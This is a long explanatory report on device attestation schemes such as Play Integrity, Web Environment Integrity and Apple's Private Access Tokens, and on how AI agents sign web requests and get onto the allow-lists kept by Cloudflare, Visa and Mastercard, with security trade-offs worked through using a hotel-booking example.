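An app that requires Play Integrity's device or strong level works only on operating systems that Google allows, as Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) explains. In 2026, some Volkswagen owners with GrapheneOS reported that the company's app no longer let them control their cars. Volkswagen support replied that the app relied on "certified Android standards" and did not support GrapheneOS or LineageOS, another independent version of Android.

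The EU has also turned to American companies for attestation in its own apps. The Android app for its Digital Identity Wallet enforces Google's Play Integrity, according to Consumer Rights Wiki. Its age-verification project planned to use Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, App Attest, and a user objected in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration* that this would make Europe more dependent on American companies. The project wants attestation to keep credentials in protected hardware, so that people can't copy and share them. But relying on Google and Apple for attestation gives them a say over who can use the EU's apps, and European officials had spent years arguing that these and other American browser makers had too much say over who could vouch for European websites.

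MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, collected in April 2025, for traces of Google's attestation services, Play Integrity and SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. Play Integrity appeared in 9% of apps with at least a million downloads and only 2.5% of those with "bank" in their technical name. Three-quarters of the banking apps that used either service still relied on SafetyNet alone, months after Google had switched it off. Some of the apps dated from as early as 2017, so these figures may understate how often people with independent phones encounter the checks. But an app can contain the code without turning anyone away, and most of the references to Play Integrity came from other companies' packages rather than the developer's own code.

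GrapheneOS complains that Play Integrity accepts phones with Google's licensed software however many years behind they are on security patches. This is true of the device level, which is better evidence of Google's approval than of security, but not of the strong level on recent versions of Android. A bank that requires only the device level could accept a phone last updated in 2020 and refuse a fully updated one running GrapheneOS.

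App developers still have good reasons to want attestation. Tsai quotes the developer Simon Støvring, who welcomed App Attest's arrival on Macs because he could use it to protect the servers behind his app's AI features from abuse. Mozilla opposes letting websites demand device attestation, but it was adding Play Integrity support to Firefox for Android, according to *Firefox for Android adding Google Integrity checks* (Sneddon, 2026).

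### Google's proposal for the web

In May 2023 Google proposed a similar check for websites, called Web Environment Integrity (WEI), in a post to a Chromium mailing list (Wiser, 2023, *Intent to Prototype*). The hotel's web page would request a token from the browser, which would get one from an attester, usually part of the operating system. The hotel's server would then verify the attester's signature. Google planned to start with Android.

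The token would contain the attester's name and its verdict on the device. Google also considered adding the browser's identity and a signal to help sites limit the number of requests from one device.

Sites collect browser data to detect bots, but they can also use it to track people. Wiser argued that WEI could protect privacy by replacing this data. Google also hoped WEI would help sites detect fake advertising views, fake engagement on social networks, cheating in games and malware that imitates banking apps.

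Wiser shared the critics' fear that sites would turn away anyone without a token. One idea to prevent this was a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold tokens on a share of visits, even from approved devices. Suppose the share is 10%, and the hotel's site gets visits from 1,000 travellers with approved phones and 200 bots with none. The hotel sees 900 visitors with tokens and 300 without, of whom 100 are real travellers. If it blocks everyone without a token, it loses a tenth of its customers. The hotel is therefore fairly unlikely to block a traveller with GrapheneOS.

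Wiser admitted that holdbacks would also let bots in, and anti-fraud companies had told Google that holdbacks would make WEI less useful to them. The hotel could also treat visitors without tokens worse instead of blocking them, for example by giving each one a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Most travellers would then see a CAPTCHA on one visit in ten, but the GrapheneOS user would see one every time. Wiser thought Google might well adopt holdbacks, but did not commit to them.

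Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, asked how anyone could build a new browser if sites relied on attestation. He also pointed out that an AI could operate a fully attested device through a bot-controlled screen, keyboard and mouse. WEI might have made bots more expensive to run, but it could not have proved that a person was present.

### The objections to Web Environment Integrity

Eric Rescorla, who used to work at Mozilla, argued in his blog post *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* that WEI would be either too weak for some of its purposes or too restrictive. He first considers a token that certifies only the device. An attacker could buy one approved phone and use it to get tokens for a huge number of bots. Limiting the number of tokens per device would force the attacker to buy more phones, but it wouldn't stop a player from cheating in a game on a legitimate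 phone.

An attestation token could stop a player from cheating in a browser game only if it covered the browser, its settings, its extensions and the operating system, and the game rejected altered versions of them. Google said that people could keep their extensions and that even a modified browser could request attestation. Rescorla replied that the token would then not show how the browser behaved. He compared the strict version, which would reject altered software, to the American telephone network before 1968, when AT&T could forbid customers to connect other companies' equipment.

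Mozilla objected that users would lose control to the attester, which would choose the acceptable devices and operating systems, and to websites, which would choose the acceptable browsers. If sites used lists of approved browsers, building a new browser would become "virtually impossible".

EFF worried most about ad blockers. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* that, under WEI, a site could have refused to serve people until they turned their blockers off. People with photosensitive epilepsy or poor sight could also have lost add-ons that make pages safe or readable for them. Google's proposal did not include a report on extensions, so EFF was criticising what WEI could become more than its first version. But Rescorla expected a similar outcome, because sites that depend on advertising would have had a large financial incentive to demand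 more information.

Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, also urged Google to retract the proposal. Google dropped it in November 2023 and proposed a narrower check for web content inside Android apps.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

Apple had brought attestation to the web in 2022, with much less protest. Its Private Access Tokens use Privacy Pass, a protocol for anonymous tokens. When a site requests a token, Apple checks the device without learning which site made the request, and a separate company signs the token without learning which device will use it. The site learns that the visitor has an acceptable Apple device, but can't identify the device or account, or tell whether the same person visited yesterday. Each device gets a limited number of tokens, so one iPhone can't supply thousands of bots.

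Mozilla likes the privacy protection and the limits in Apple's design, but objects that visitors can only get a token by using a device that the manufacturer ultimately controls. The privacy also depends on Apple and the company that signs the tokens not sharing what they know with each other. Mozilla says the design therefore can't safely let other organisations vouch for people, because in an open system one party could play both roles. If many sites required such tokens, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies.

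Sites have had little chance to go that far, because a hotel that required Apple's tokens would lose all its customers who use Windows or Android. This probably explains much of the difference in public reaction to Apple's tokens and WEI. Google's Chrome is the most widely used browser, so a site could more realistically have required WEI. Rescorla also considers Apple's tokens less harmful because they are meant to attest only to the device, not the software on it.

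The tokens don't separate people from agents very well either. An agent that uses Safari on its user's Mac could presumably get the same tokens as the user, while an honest hosted agent on a Linux server could not get any.

### Scanning a QR code to prove a person is there

In April 2026 Google announced a new challenge for visitors that its systems find suspicious, as part of an expanded version of its CAPTCHA service. Google calls it reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, describes it as a way to prove human presence and make automated fraud "economically unviable". If the hotel used it, a suspicious booking would go through these steps, according to Google Cloud:

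1. The hotel's page shows a QR code.
2. The traveller scans it with a phone and, on Android, presses a button to confirm.
3. The phone carries out the verification in its TEE.
4. The traveller presses "Done" and can go on with the booking.

A traveller already browsing on a phone gets a button instead of the code. Android phones need a recent version of Google Play services, the package of Google software that most independent systems leave out. iPhones can use a small temporary app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found that Google's support page had listed the Play services requirement since at least October 2025, months before the announcement.

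heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* warned that the requirement could become a problem for people with Google-free phones. EFF considers the scheme as bad as WEI because it makes it easier for services to block independent Android. GrapheneOS users can install Play services as an ordinary app, so whether they pass would depend on what else Google checks.

The current QR challenge is milder than EFF's comparison suggests. Google calls it experimental and lets people choose a visual or audio puzzle instead. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* listed the challenge as a preview feature, meaning it had not reached general release. But the puzzles may not remain available, since sites with serious fraud problems may eventually want to turn them off. Google introduced the QR code because automated programs and paid workers can sometimes get past the puzzles.

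Google also needs much less cooperation for the QR check than it did for WEI. WEI was a proposed web standard, so other browser makers could refuse to support it and the public could object before it launched. The QR check is a product that a site adds to its own pages, and it works in other companies' browsers. Zhen says that Google's fraud protection already covers more than 14 million domains, so Google could introduce the check widely if the domains' owners agreed.

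The check can't show that the person with the phone is making the booking, or that they wanted it. An agent could send the QR code to its user, who might scan it without knowing what the agent was doing. A fraudster could also pay people to scan codes. Paying them would cost more than solving puzzles with software, which is probably why Google's announcement emphasises the economics of fraud.

### A shared list for security keys

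The FIDO Alliance has a less centralised way to handle attestation for security keys, the small devices people plug into a computer to log in. It is an industry association whose members include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the key maker Yubico.

Suppose a hotel employee registers a security key with hotel.example. The hotel can ask for attestation, and the device signs its reply with a signing key shared by many devices of the same model. The hotel checks the signature using FIDO's metadata service, a signed file that anyone can download for free. The file lists each model's expected root certificates, certification level and any known security problems.

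Device makers vouch for their own devices, the FIDO Alliance keeps a list of models, and websites check devices against it. A maker can apply for certification without joining the Alliance but must pay a fee, and the higher levels require tests by an accredited laboratory. FIDO can withdraw a certification or mark a model as revoked, but each website decides whether to keep accepting that model.

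The large companies still have more influence because top-level members fill the Alliance's board. But many websites don't request attestation, so a student who builds her own security key can use it on those sites without anyone's approval. She would have trouble only with stricter sites, such as an employer's site that accepts only a few certified models.

### European phone makers' alternative to Play Integrity

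In early 2026 a group of small European companies began developing UnifiedAttestation, a replacement for Play Integrity. The German phone maker Volla leads the group, and the other members are Murena, Iodé and Apostrophy, which all offer Android systems without Google's services. heise online's *Paying without Google* describes three planned parts: a service in the operating system that apps can query, a decentralised service that checks the operating system's certificate, and an open set of tests for certifying a system on a particular phone model. The software will be open source.

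Members will test and certify one another's phones. Volla's chief executive, Jörg Wurzer, argues that checks by competitors will strengthen trust. Competitors may be good at finding each other's faults, but they also have a reason to approve each other's phones, because banks will take a larger group more seriously. The group wants to put the project under the Eclipse Foundation, a large European open-source organisation. For now, the members decide which phones pass, and the plan as heise online reports it includes no procedure for expelling a member who certifies insecure phones.

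GrapheneOS refuses to take part, arguing that companies selling phones should not decide which operating systems people can use for apps. According to *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* (Johannsen, 2026), GrapheneOS thinks the project would only replace Google's gatekeeper with a European one, and wants the EU to ban such systems altogether. If banks and governments need proof of security, GrapheneOS wants them to publish standards that any operating system can meet, with free certification for even the smallest projects.

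Android's hardware attestation can already report which key signed the phone's operating system, so a bank could keep its own list of acceptable keys or use lists from several independent organisations, somewhat like browsers' root stores. Google would normally still certify the phone's attestation key, but it would no longer decide which operating systems the bank accepted. However, the bank would have to maintain the list, which it doesn't have to do with Play Integrity.

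UnifiedAttestation was still at an early stage in March 2026, with no public timetable, and app developers will have to add support for it. Other plans would also divide up the roles that Google now combines. *Federated Infrastructure Layer for Cross-Platform Device and Application Attestation* (Lu, 2026) proposes a system in which several organisations vouch for devices, with no platform owner at the centre. It is only an individual draft at the IETF. For servers, DigiCert (2026) announced that it would independently validate workloads running on Google's cloud.

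### Competition law

GrapheneOS wants regulators to abolish Play Integrity, but no competition authority appears to have ruled on whether Google may use attestation in this way. EFF points out that Google has lost three federal antitrust cases in the United States, over its search engine, app store and advertising business.

The closest precedent is the European Commission's 2018 decision to fine Google €4.34 billion over Android. The Commission objected, among other things, to contracts that let phone makers offer Google's apps only if they sold no phones with unapproved versions of Android. The EU's General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022.

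Play Integrity can also keep people away from independent operating systems. A phone maker may be free to sell a phone with /e/OS, Murena's system, but customers will hesitate to buy it if their bank's app won't run. Google could argue that it only supplies the verdict and the bank decides what to do with it, but that argument would be stronger if developers had an equally convenient way to accept a secure operating system that Google has not certified.

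## How agents sign their web requests

The travel agent at agent.example runs on a server, so neither Apple nor Google can vouch for it as they do for a phone. Its operator can instead sign each request with a private key and publish the matching public key on its website, where the hotel can look it up.

Web Bot Auth is the draft protocol for signing agents' web requests. Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google respectively, set out the September 2026 version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They want a site to be able to recognize a party it has dealt with before, even if the two have no prior arrangement.

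### A signed request, step by step

When the agent asks for the room, it adds three headers, which are lines of text that accompany a web request.

| Header | What it contains for the hotel |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The place to find the sender's public keys, here agent.example |
| Signature-Input | A list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times of signing and expiry, a fingerprint of the key, and the tag "web-bot-auth" |
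| Signature | The signature itself |

The signature must cover the Signature-Agent line and either the name of the site or the full address of the page. Everything else is optional. Because the signature covers the name hotel.example, a dishonest hotel can't reuse the headers to pose as the travel agent on an airline's site.

The operator lists its public keys in a small file called a key directory, at a fixed path on its own domain: /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The hotel could check signatures itself, but Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, reports that in most deployments a server in front of the site does it. For hotel.example, that server belongs to its filtering company:

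1. The company reads the Signature-Agent line and looks for a saved copy of agent.example's directory.
2. If it has none, it opens an HTTPS connection to agent.example, checks the site's certificate and downloads the directory.
3. It picks the key whose fingerprint matches the one in the request.
4. It verifies the signature and checks that it has not expired.
5. It keeps the directory for later requests.

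In the notation used for certificates, and again leaving out the intermediate certificate, the company needs four answers:

- verify(CA's public key, certificate for agent.example, signature) → yes
- fingerprint of a key in the directory = fingerprint in the request → yes
- verify(that key, covered parts of the request, signature) → yes
- time of signing ≤ now ≤ time of expiry → yes

Downloading the directory carries some risk because a stranger chose the address. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the company's own network, or of a server that sends an enormous file very slowly. Meunier and Major recommend refusing private addresses and limiting the size and duration of each download.

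If agent.example's website is down and the company has no saved copy of its public key, it can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as unverified rather than invalid. They also point out that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person, an honest bot or a dishonest one. The hotel can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature, but a traveller's browser can't supply one.

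### What a valid signature proves

If all four answers are yes, the hotel knows that someone with a key published by agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether the request is authorised.

The agent's identity is therefore a URL, much as a domain-validated certificate identifies a domain rather than a company. A thief who registers agent-lisbon.example can publish a key there and send the hotel valid signatures.

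Because the URL is the identity, an operator can change keys without losing its reputation. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one, and sites still recognise agent.example. But the reputation also passes to whoever controls the domain. If the travel company closes and a card thief buys agent.example, the thief inherits the reputation the company built over years, and nothing in the protocol alerts the hotel.

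An operator with a bad record can escape it by moving to a new domain. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The hotel can protect itself by giving unfamiliar domains very little trust at first, for example by letting each book only one room a day, but this also restricts honest newcomers.

The check also has to connect the key to the right URL. At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can put anyone else's public key on their own site, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). A careless verifier could make impersonation easy even without a stolen key. Suppose the filtering company stores keys by fingerprint alone:

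1. A thief publishes a key at thief.example and sends one correctly signed request, so the company saves the key.
2. The thief signs a second request with the same key but writes agent.example in the Signature-Agent line.
3. The company finds the key in its memory, verifies the signature and credits the request to agent.example.

The real operator couldn't detect or stop this, because the company never downloads agent.example's directory. The current draft therefore requires verifiers to look up the URL and the key together.

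### Why agent identity already rests on the web PKI

The hotel accepts that the directory belongs to agent.example because a CA has certified that domain. Meunier and Major state that authority over the domain comes from the TLS connection, the encrypted connection behind HTTPS, and that their optional extra checks don't add to that authority. Web Bot Auth thus relies on the same trust anchors as browsers, but the filtering company checks the certificate instead of a browser.

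The guest who writes her own booking script can get a free certificate for her domain, put a key file there and start signing her script's requests without applying to Cloudflare, Google or anyone else. The hotel still has to decide whether to serve her.

But agents also inherit the weaknesses of certificates. An attacker who hijacks the route to agent.example might obtain a false certificate, as Birge-Lee and colleagues did in their experiment. If the hijack also diverts the filtering company's traffic, the attacker can answer its request with a directory that lists the attacker's key. Because the company saves that directory, a hijack of a few minutes could let the attacker sign as agent.example for a day or more.

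Certificate Transparency may not help much here, because the filtering company downloads the directory with its own software, and many programs other than browsers accept a certificate without a receipt from a public log. An operator can reduce the risk with a CAA record naming the CAs it uses, and filtering companies could require the receipts. The draft has no similar public log for directories, so agent.example can't easily find out if someone has shown the hotel a false one.

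Meunier and Major also let operators publish keys at an ordinary web address instead of the reserved path. This is weaker evidence that the domain's owner published the key, because a certificate covers a whole host rather than a single page. On a site where users can upload files, any of them could publish a key.

### How long a stolen key keeps working

If a thief copies agent.example's private key, the operator can remove the public key from its directory. But Web Bot Auth has no revocation, and the operator cannot notify the sites that saved a copy of the public key. Each site finds out that the key was removed when it next downloads the directory.

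The directory tells sites how long they may keep it. In the draft's example this is 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours. If the filtering company downloaded the directory at 9:00 on Monday and the operator removes the key at 9:01, the company could accept the thief's signatures until 9:00 on Tuesday. In general:

time the thief has = time until the operator removes the key + time left on the site's saved copy

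The last term ranges from zero to 24 hours, and averages 12 if sites download the directory at random times. This is much better than waiting for a 47-day website certificate to expire, but a thief could still make many fraudulent bookings in a day.

An operator could tell sites to keep the directory for only five minutes. Each verifier would then download it up to 288 times a day instead of once. That seems manageable for a small file, especially when one large filtering company can use the same copy for all its customers' sites.

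A site must not delete its saved keys just because agent.example's server doesn't answer, since a brief outage would then make every site reject an honest agent. A thief who can knock the directory offline might therefore keep a stolen key working for longer than 24 hours, depending on how long each site relies on an old copy. Most browsers made a similar choice by accepting certificates when revocation queries go unanswered.

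Meunier and Major say that short signature lifetimes are the only measure that takes effect faster than removing the key. But a short lifetime mainly limits the use of a copied signature, since a thief with the private key can keep making new signatures.

If nobody notices the theft, the main limit is the key's own expiry date. The key in the draft's sample directory lasts 30 days.

### Reusing a signature from another request

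A thief may be able to misuse an agent's signature without having its key, because the minimum signature in Web Bot Auth covers the name hotel.example but not the page or the details of the booking.

Suppose the agent asks for the list of free rooms at 10:00 and signs the request for 24 hours, the longest lifetime that Meunier and Major recommend. HTTPS encrypts the headers on their way to the filtering company, but they may end up in a server log. A thief who finds the log at 15:00 can attach the same headers to forty bookings, and every one of them will pass until 10:00 the next day. The operator can prevent this by signing more of each request:

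| What the signature covers | What a thief can do with a copy before it expires |
|---|---|
| The site's name | Send any request to hotel.example |
| The site's name and the method (fetching a page or submitting a form) | Send any request of the same type |
| The method and the full address | Submit the same form with different details |
| The method, the full address and a hash of the form's contents | Repeat the same booking |
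| All of these and a nonce that the hotel accepts only once | Nothing, if the hotel has already received the original |

The draft doesn't require a hash of each message's contents, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and because agents would have to hold the whole message in memory before sending it. That makes sense for a crawler, but it is a poor default for an agent that books travel, because its most important request is the one that submits the booking.

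Nonces also have a drawback. To reject a repeat, all the servers that check signatures have to share a record of used nonces and update it as they accept each request. According to Rijo, Cloudflare doesn't check for repeats and instead advises operators to make signatures expire after about a minute. For a booking, signing a hash of the contents and setting a one-minute expiry would limit the thief to resending the same booking within that minute.

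### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

Web Bot Auth is mostly a set of rules for using a general standard for signing web messages, which the IETF published in February 2024. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) described the idea in a draft dated 7 May 2025, and Cloudflare announced it on 15 May.

Cloudflare began using signatures in its programme for verified bots on 1 July 2025. On the same day it started a private test of a system that charges crawlers for pages. Rijo links the two, because a site can't charge a crawler without knowing whose it is.

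The IETF chartered a working group on 23 October 2025, but the group did not immediately accept the proposal. At its meeting in Montreal on 4 November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and wanted the group to define the problem and the use cases first. Campbell also suggested mutual TLS, in which the client presents its own certificate when the connection opens, as a less demanding method.

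Meunier and Major put the signature in the request itself, so operators don't have to change how they set up encrypted connections, and the signature can pass through the filtering company's server to the hotel. With mutual TLS, the agent would prove its identity only to the server at the other end of the connection, usually the filtering company's.

The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, after more than ten months in which it had no documents of its own. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it. Several large companies had been using the protocol for much of that time:

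| Company | What it signs | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT Agent | The signature does not show which customer is using it |
| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent, under the name agent.bot.goog | Google calls this experimental |
| Amazon | Browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents | Customers share one key, though Amazon plans separate ones |
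| Cloudflare | Requests from Browser Run, its hosted browser | Customers can control the browser |

Cloudflare also checks signatures for sites on its network, and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support. Google still tells sites to rely mainly on IP addresses and the domain names registered for them, and to use signatures as extra evidence.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many agent requests are signed. Meunier and Major write only that most web requests are not. The closest figure comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which surveyed 30 agents before Google's launch and found that one signed its requests.

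Signing also makes an agent easier to block, so operators need an incentive to do it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that BrowserUse advertises an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". A company that advertises this has little reason to sign until sites treat signed agents noticeably better than unsigned ones.

### Which customer is behind the signature

The hotel can't tell from a signature whether a request is for the honeymoon couple or the card thief, and it may not even learn that the request came from agent.example. In August 2025 Cloudflare introduced a category called signed agents, which its *The age of agents* defines as agents that end users generally direct but whose platform signs the requests. If agent.example rents its browsers from Amazon and uses the shared key, the hotel learns only that the request came through Amazon's service. Every travel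 company, price scraper and thief using that key has the same identity.

The agent and the platform can both sign a request. The hotel would then know that the platform forwarded a request signed by agent.example, but not whether agent.example had authorised the platform to act for it, or whether the couple had authorised agent.example. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a future document.

Giving each user a key would create a different problem, because every site would see the same key and could use it to track that person. Meunier and Major therefore advise tying keys to a company or a role. The guest with her own script has no good way to follow this advice. If she signs from her personal domain, the hotel, the airline and the newspaper can all tell that the same person visited.

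In November 2026 Cloudflare offered sites a partial solution. Its *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from websites. According to Rijo's summary of the company's case in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), a site used to be able to block such intermediaries and ask people to visit directly, but it can't do that once most of its traffic comes from agents. Cloudflare expects this may happen soon, but gives no date and no figure for agents' current share of traffic.

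Its solution is to let a site act against one account behind a shared agent, using a Hashed User ID. This was originally a tool against account fraud. Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, explains that Cloudflare takes the username that someone enters on a site and hashes it into an identifier that is stable but different for each domain. Cloudflare says it does not store the username. For the hotel, it could work like this:

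1. The couple and the thief each use the travel agent to log in to their accounts at hotel.example.
2. Cloudflare calculates a different identifier for each account.
3. The hotel notices that one of them has tried twenty stolen cards.
4. The hotel blocks that identifier, and the couple can still book through the same agent.

The hotel and the airline can't match the identifiers they see, as with the pseudonyms in Direct Anonymous Attestation. But a Hashed User ID depends only on a username, so the thief can get a new one by opening another account. Cloudflare's separate checks for throwaway email addresses make this harder, but they don't hinder a thief who takes over a real customer's account.

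The agent's operator contributes nothing to the identifier, so the identifier is not evidence that the customer wanted the booking. Someone who books without logging in has no identifier at all. The small hotel may also be unable to use the feature, because Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* offers it only to companies with its enterprise bot-management service. A hotel that manages its own accounts could block the thief's account without the identifier. Cloudflare's version mainly makes it easier to spot patterns of abuse and stop the requests before they reach the hotel's server.

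Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to develop open standards for showing whom an agent works for. It had not named the members when Rijo reported on it. Web Bot Auth already provides part of the mechanism, because it lets an operator add and sign further headers. For example, agent.example could send a pseudonym for each customer, as Google asked for in 2025. Hotels would need an agreed format to read it, and they would have to trust agent.example not to give a blocked customer a new pseudonym.

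## Who decides which signed agents are let in

Once the hotel's filtering company has verified a signature and knows that a request came from agent.example, somebody still has to decide whether to let agent.example in. The hotel won't investigate every travel agent that visits its site, so in practice it relies on a list of agents that someone else has approved. The main lists so far belong to Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard.

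### How an agent gets onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare used to keep two categories, verified bots and signed agents. Verified bots mostly worked for their own operators, as a search crawler does. Signed agents, which Cloudflare added in August 2025, worked for many different users. The first were ChatGPT Agent, Goose (an open-source agent from the payments company Block), and the hosted browsers of Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare itself.

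In July 2026 Cloudflare merged the categories, and it now calls every approved bot or agent "Verified". It labels each one "direct" if only its operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if a wide range of users can. The travel agent would be an intermediary.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two requirements. The applicant must identify itself honestly, either with a Web Bot Auth signature or by an older method, such as a published list of IP addresses with a stable User-Agent string. A signature is not enough by itself, because the applicant must also behave well. It must keep to a reasonable rate of requests, obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner states what bots may fetch, and not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences.

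An older version of the rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, also required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that Cloudflare could find the bot in its traffic samples. The current rules mention no minimum. If Cloudflare still applied that minimum, the guest who books a room once a year with her own script could not qualify.

An operator applies by filling in a form in its Cloudflare account, stating what the bot does, how it uses what it reads and who runs it. Until August 2026, an employee judged every application by hand against an internal rubric. Laxman reports in *BotBase for Operators* that yearly submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023, so software now does the first review. It looks for duplicates, checks that the User-Agent pattern doesn't overlap with another bot's, and tests whether the signature or IP list works. Cloudflare can immediately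 add a bot that passes, and sends doubtful cases to its staff.

This helps honest newcomers, and it resembles the automatic domain checks that made certificates easy to get. But these checks mostly concern identity, and a new agent has had little chance to show whether it behaves well.

### What a place on the list is worth

Before July 2026, Cloudflare by default blocked unverified bots and let verified ones through. It still blocks unverified bots by default, but Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that verification now only makes a bot "allowable". A verified bot gets in if the site also allows what the bot does.

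Every Cloudflare customer, including those on the free plan, can set separate rules for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. The customer can allow each type, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking agents also blocks verified agents.

Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements. It reasons that an advertisement suggests the owner wants a person to see the page. The hotel's booking page probably has no advertisements, so a verified travel agent could still use it, but it might be unable to read a travel blog's review of the hotel.

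Cloudflare is also experimenting with a header that identifies who is using an intermediary. If agent.example runs on a rented browser platform, the platform could add a header naming agent.example to each request. The hotel could then allow agent.example without allowing all the platform's other customers, although it would have to trust the platform to give the right name.

### Refusal and removal

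Laxman promised that rejected applicants would see the reason and the steps needed to fix the problem. According to Cloudflare's documentation in October 2026, however, the dashboard still did not show the reason, and applicants were asked to contact the support team. Operators can correct and resubmit their applications, but neither document describes a formal appeal.

Cloudflare removes a service from its list of allowed bots if the service breaches the requirements. Cloudflare's examples include using a bot for something other than its declared purpose, leaving security flaws unpatched, and listing IP addresses that other services share. A bot also loses its status if Cloudflare finds it breaking a site's stated limits on reusing content.

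Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across Cloudflare's network "a deterrent with teeth". For an agent company, that loss could be as serious as distrust is for a CA. Browser makers usually move slowly because distrusting a CA can break thousands of innocent websites. Removing an agent mainly hurts its own operator and users, so Cloudflare has good reason to act faster. But distrusted CAs have usually had years to defend themselves in public argument, and Cloudflare's rules don't provide a similar opportunity for agents.

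### The payment companies' lists

Visa and Mastercard have a more direct interest in which agents can shop, because a bad purchase can lead to a disputed card payment. In October 2025 Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard introduced a framework to help shops accept purchases that AI agents make through its Agent Pay scheme. Visa (2025) developed its protocol with Cloudflare, and Mastercard also worked with Cloudflare.

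Both schemes use Web Bot Auth signatures, but they change where the hotel's filter looks for the key. Normally the filter would download it from agent.example. In these schemes, an agent registers with the payment company, which lists the agent's public key in its own directory. The hotel then relies on Visa or Mastercard to say which keys belong to approved agents. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, when Cloudflare checks such a request for the hotel, it also rejects the request if it repeats a recently used nonce, and reads a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

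Visa asks much more of an applicant than Cloudflare does. The operator must become an approved participant in Visa Intelligent Commerce, its programme for agent payments, and register with the Visa Agent Registry Service. It must also join Visa's systems for card tokens (substitutes for card numbers) and passkeys, and meet Visa's compliance and security requirements. The operator's software must be tested in a sandbox and then in a certification environment before it can handle real payments. Visa must approve the move to each new stage. Connecting to the sandbox takes about ten business days.

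A small operator can go through an "agent enabler", a company that connects to Visa for several agents and manages their certification. Registration still requires a legal name, a public website and either a business identifier, such as a VAT number, or details of a relationship with a bank that handles card payments. The guest with the homemade script probably has neither a business identifier nor such a bank relationship.

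Visa's guide to joining does not explain how Visa would remove an agent or hear an appeal. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* mentions vetting for "trust and reliability" but does not give the standards used.

Mastercard's public account is vaguer. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, writes that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may transact, but doesn't list the criteria. An approved agent pays with a special token that fits into an ordinary card form. The hotel wouldn't need new code, because the network that delivers its website can check the signature. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes documentation stating that "only registered agents can transact". This must refer to payments with Mastercard's agent tokens, since an unregistered agent could presumably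 still type its user's card number into the form if the hotel's filter let it through.

Lohe and Allen announced plans for a rule that sites could switch on to let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass their other bot and firewall rules. This would be convenient for a shop that blocks most automated traffic but doesn't want to lose sales. If many shops used the rule and blocked all other agents, payment companies would decide which agents could even look at prices.

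### Lists that anyone can publish

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, a 2026 draft by Guerreiro (Cloudflare), Kirazci (Amazon) and Meunier (Cloudflare), proposes a more open arrangement. A registry is a text file of web addresses, usually one for each agent. Each address leads to a "signature agent card", on which the operator can give the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose, its expected request rate, which robots.txt rules it obeys and where to find its keys.

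Anyone can publish such a file, for example on the code-sharing site GitHub. If Portugal's hotel associations wanted their own list, it could work like this:

1. The associations check some travel agents and publish a file with their addresses.
2. The hotel, or its filtering company, adds the file to the registries it accepts.
3. When a signed request arrives, the filter checks it against the keys of the listed agents.
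4. If the associations remove an agent, they can send a signed notice to the filters that have registered for such notices, which should download the list again to confirm.

With the notice, filters could cut off a bad agent before their next routine download. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Cloudflare has published code that lets a site specify which registries to use.

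The draft describes a file format and leaves rules for admission, audits and appeals to whoever publishes the list. Operators write their own cards, so the operator of a scraper could describe it as a polite travel agent, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious operators may enter details that aren't theirs. A publisher can also require a login to read its list, in which case outsiders may not know who is on it.

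This makes the system open to newcomers only in a weak sense. The associations could publish a list immediately, but it would have no effect unless hotels or their filtering companies accepted it.

### How the lists differ from browsers' root stores

| | Browsers' root stores | Cloudflare's list | Visa's and Mastercard's lists | Lists under the registry draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is listed | CAs | Individual bots and agents | Individual shopping agents | Whichever agents the publisher picks |
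| Who curates | Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla | Cloudflare | Each payment company | Anyone |
| Who checks applicants | Outside auditors, the root programs and the public | Cloudflare | The payment company | Up to the publisher |
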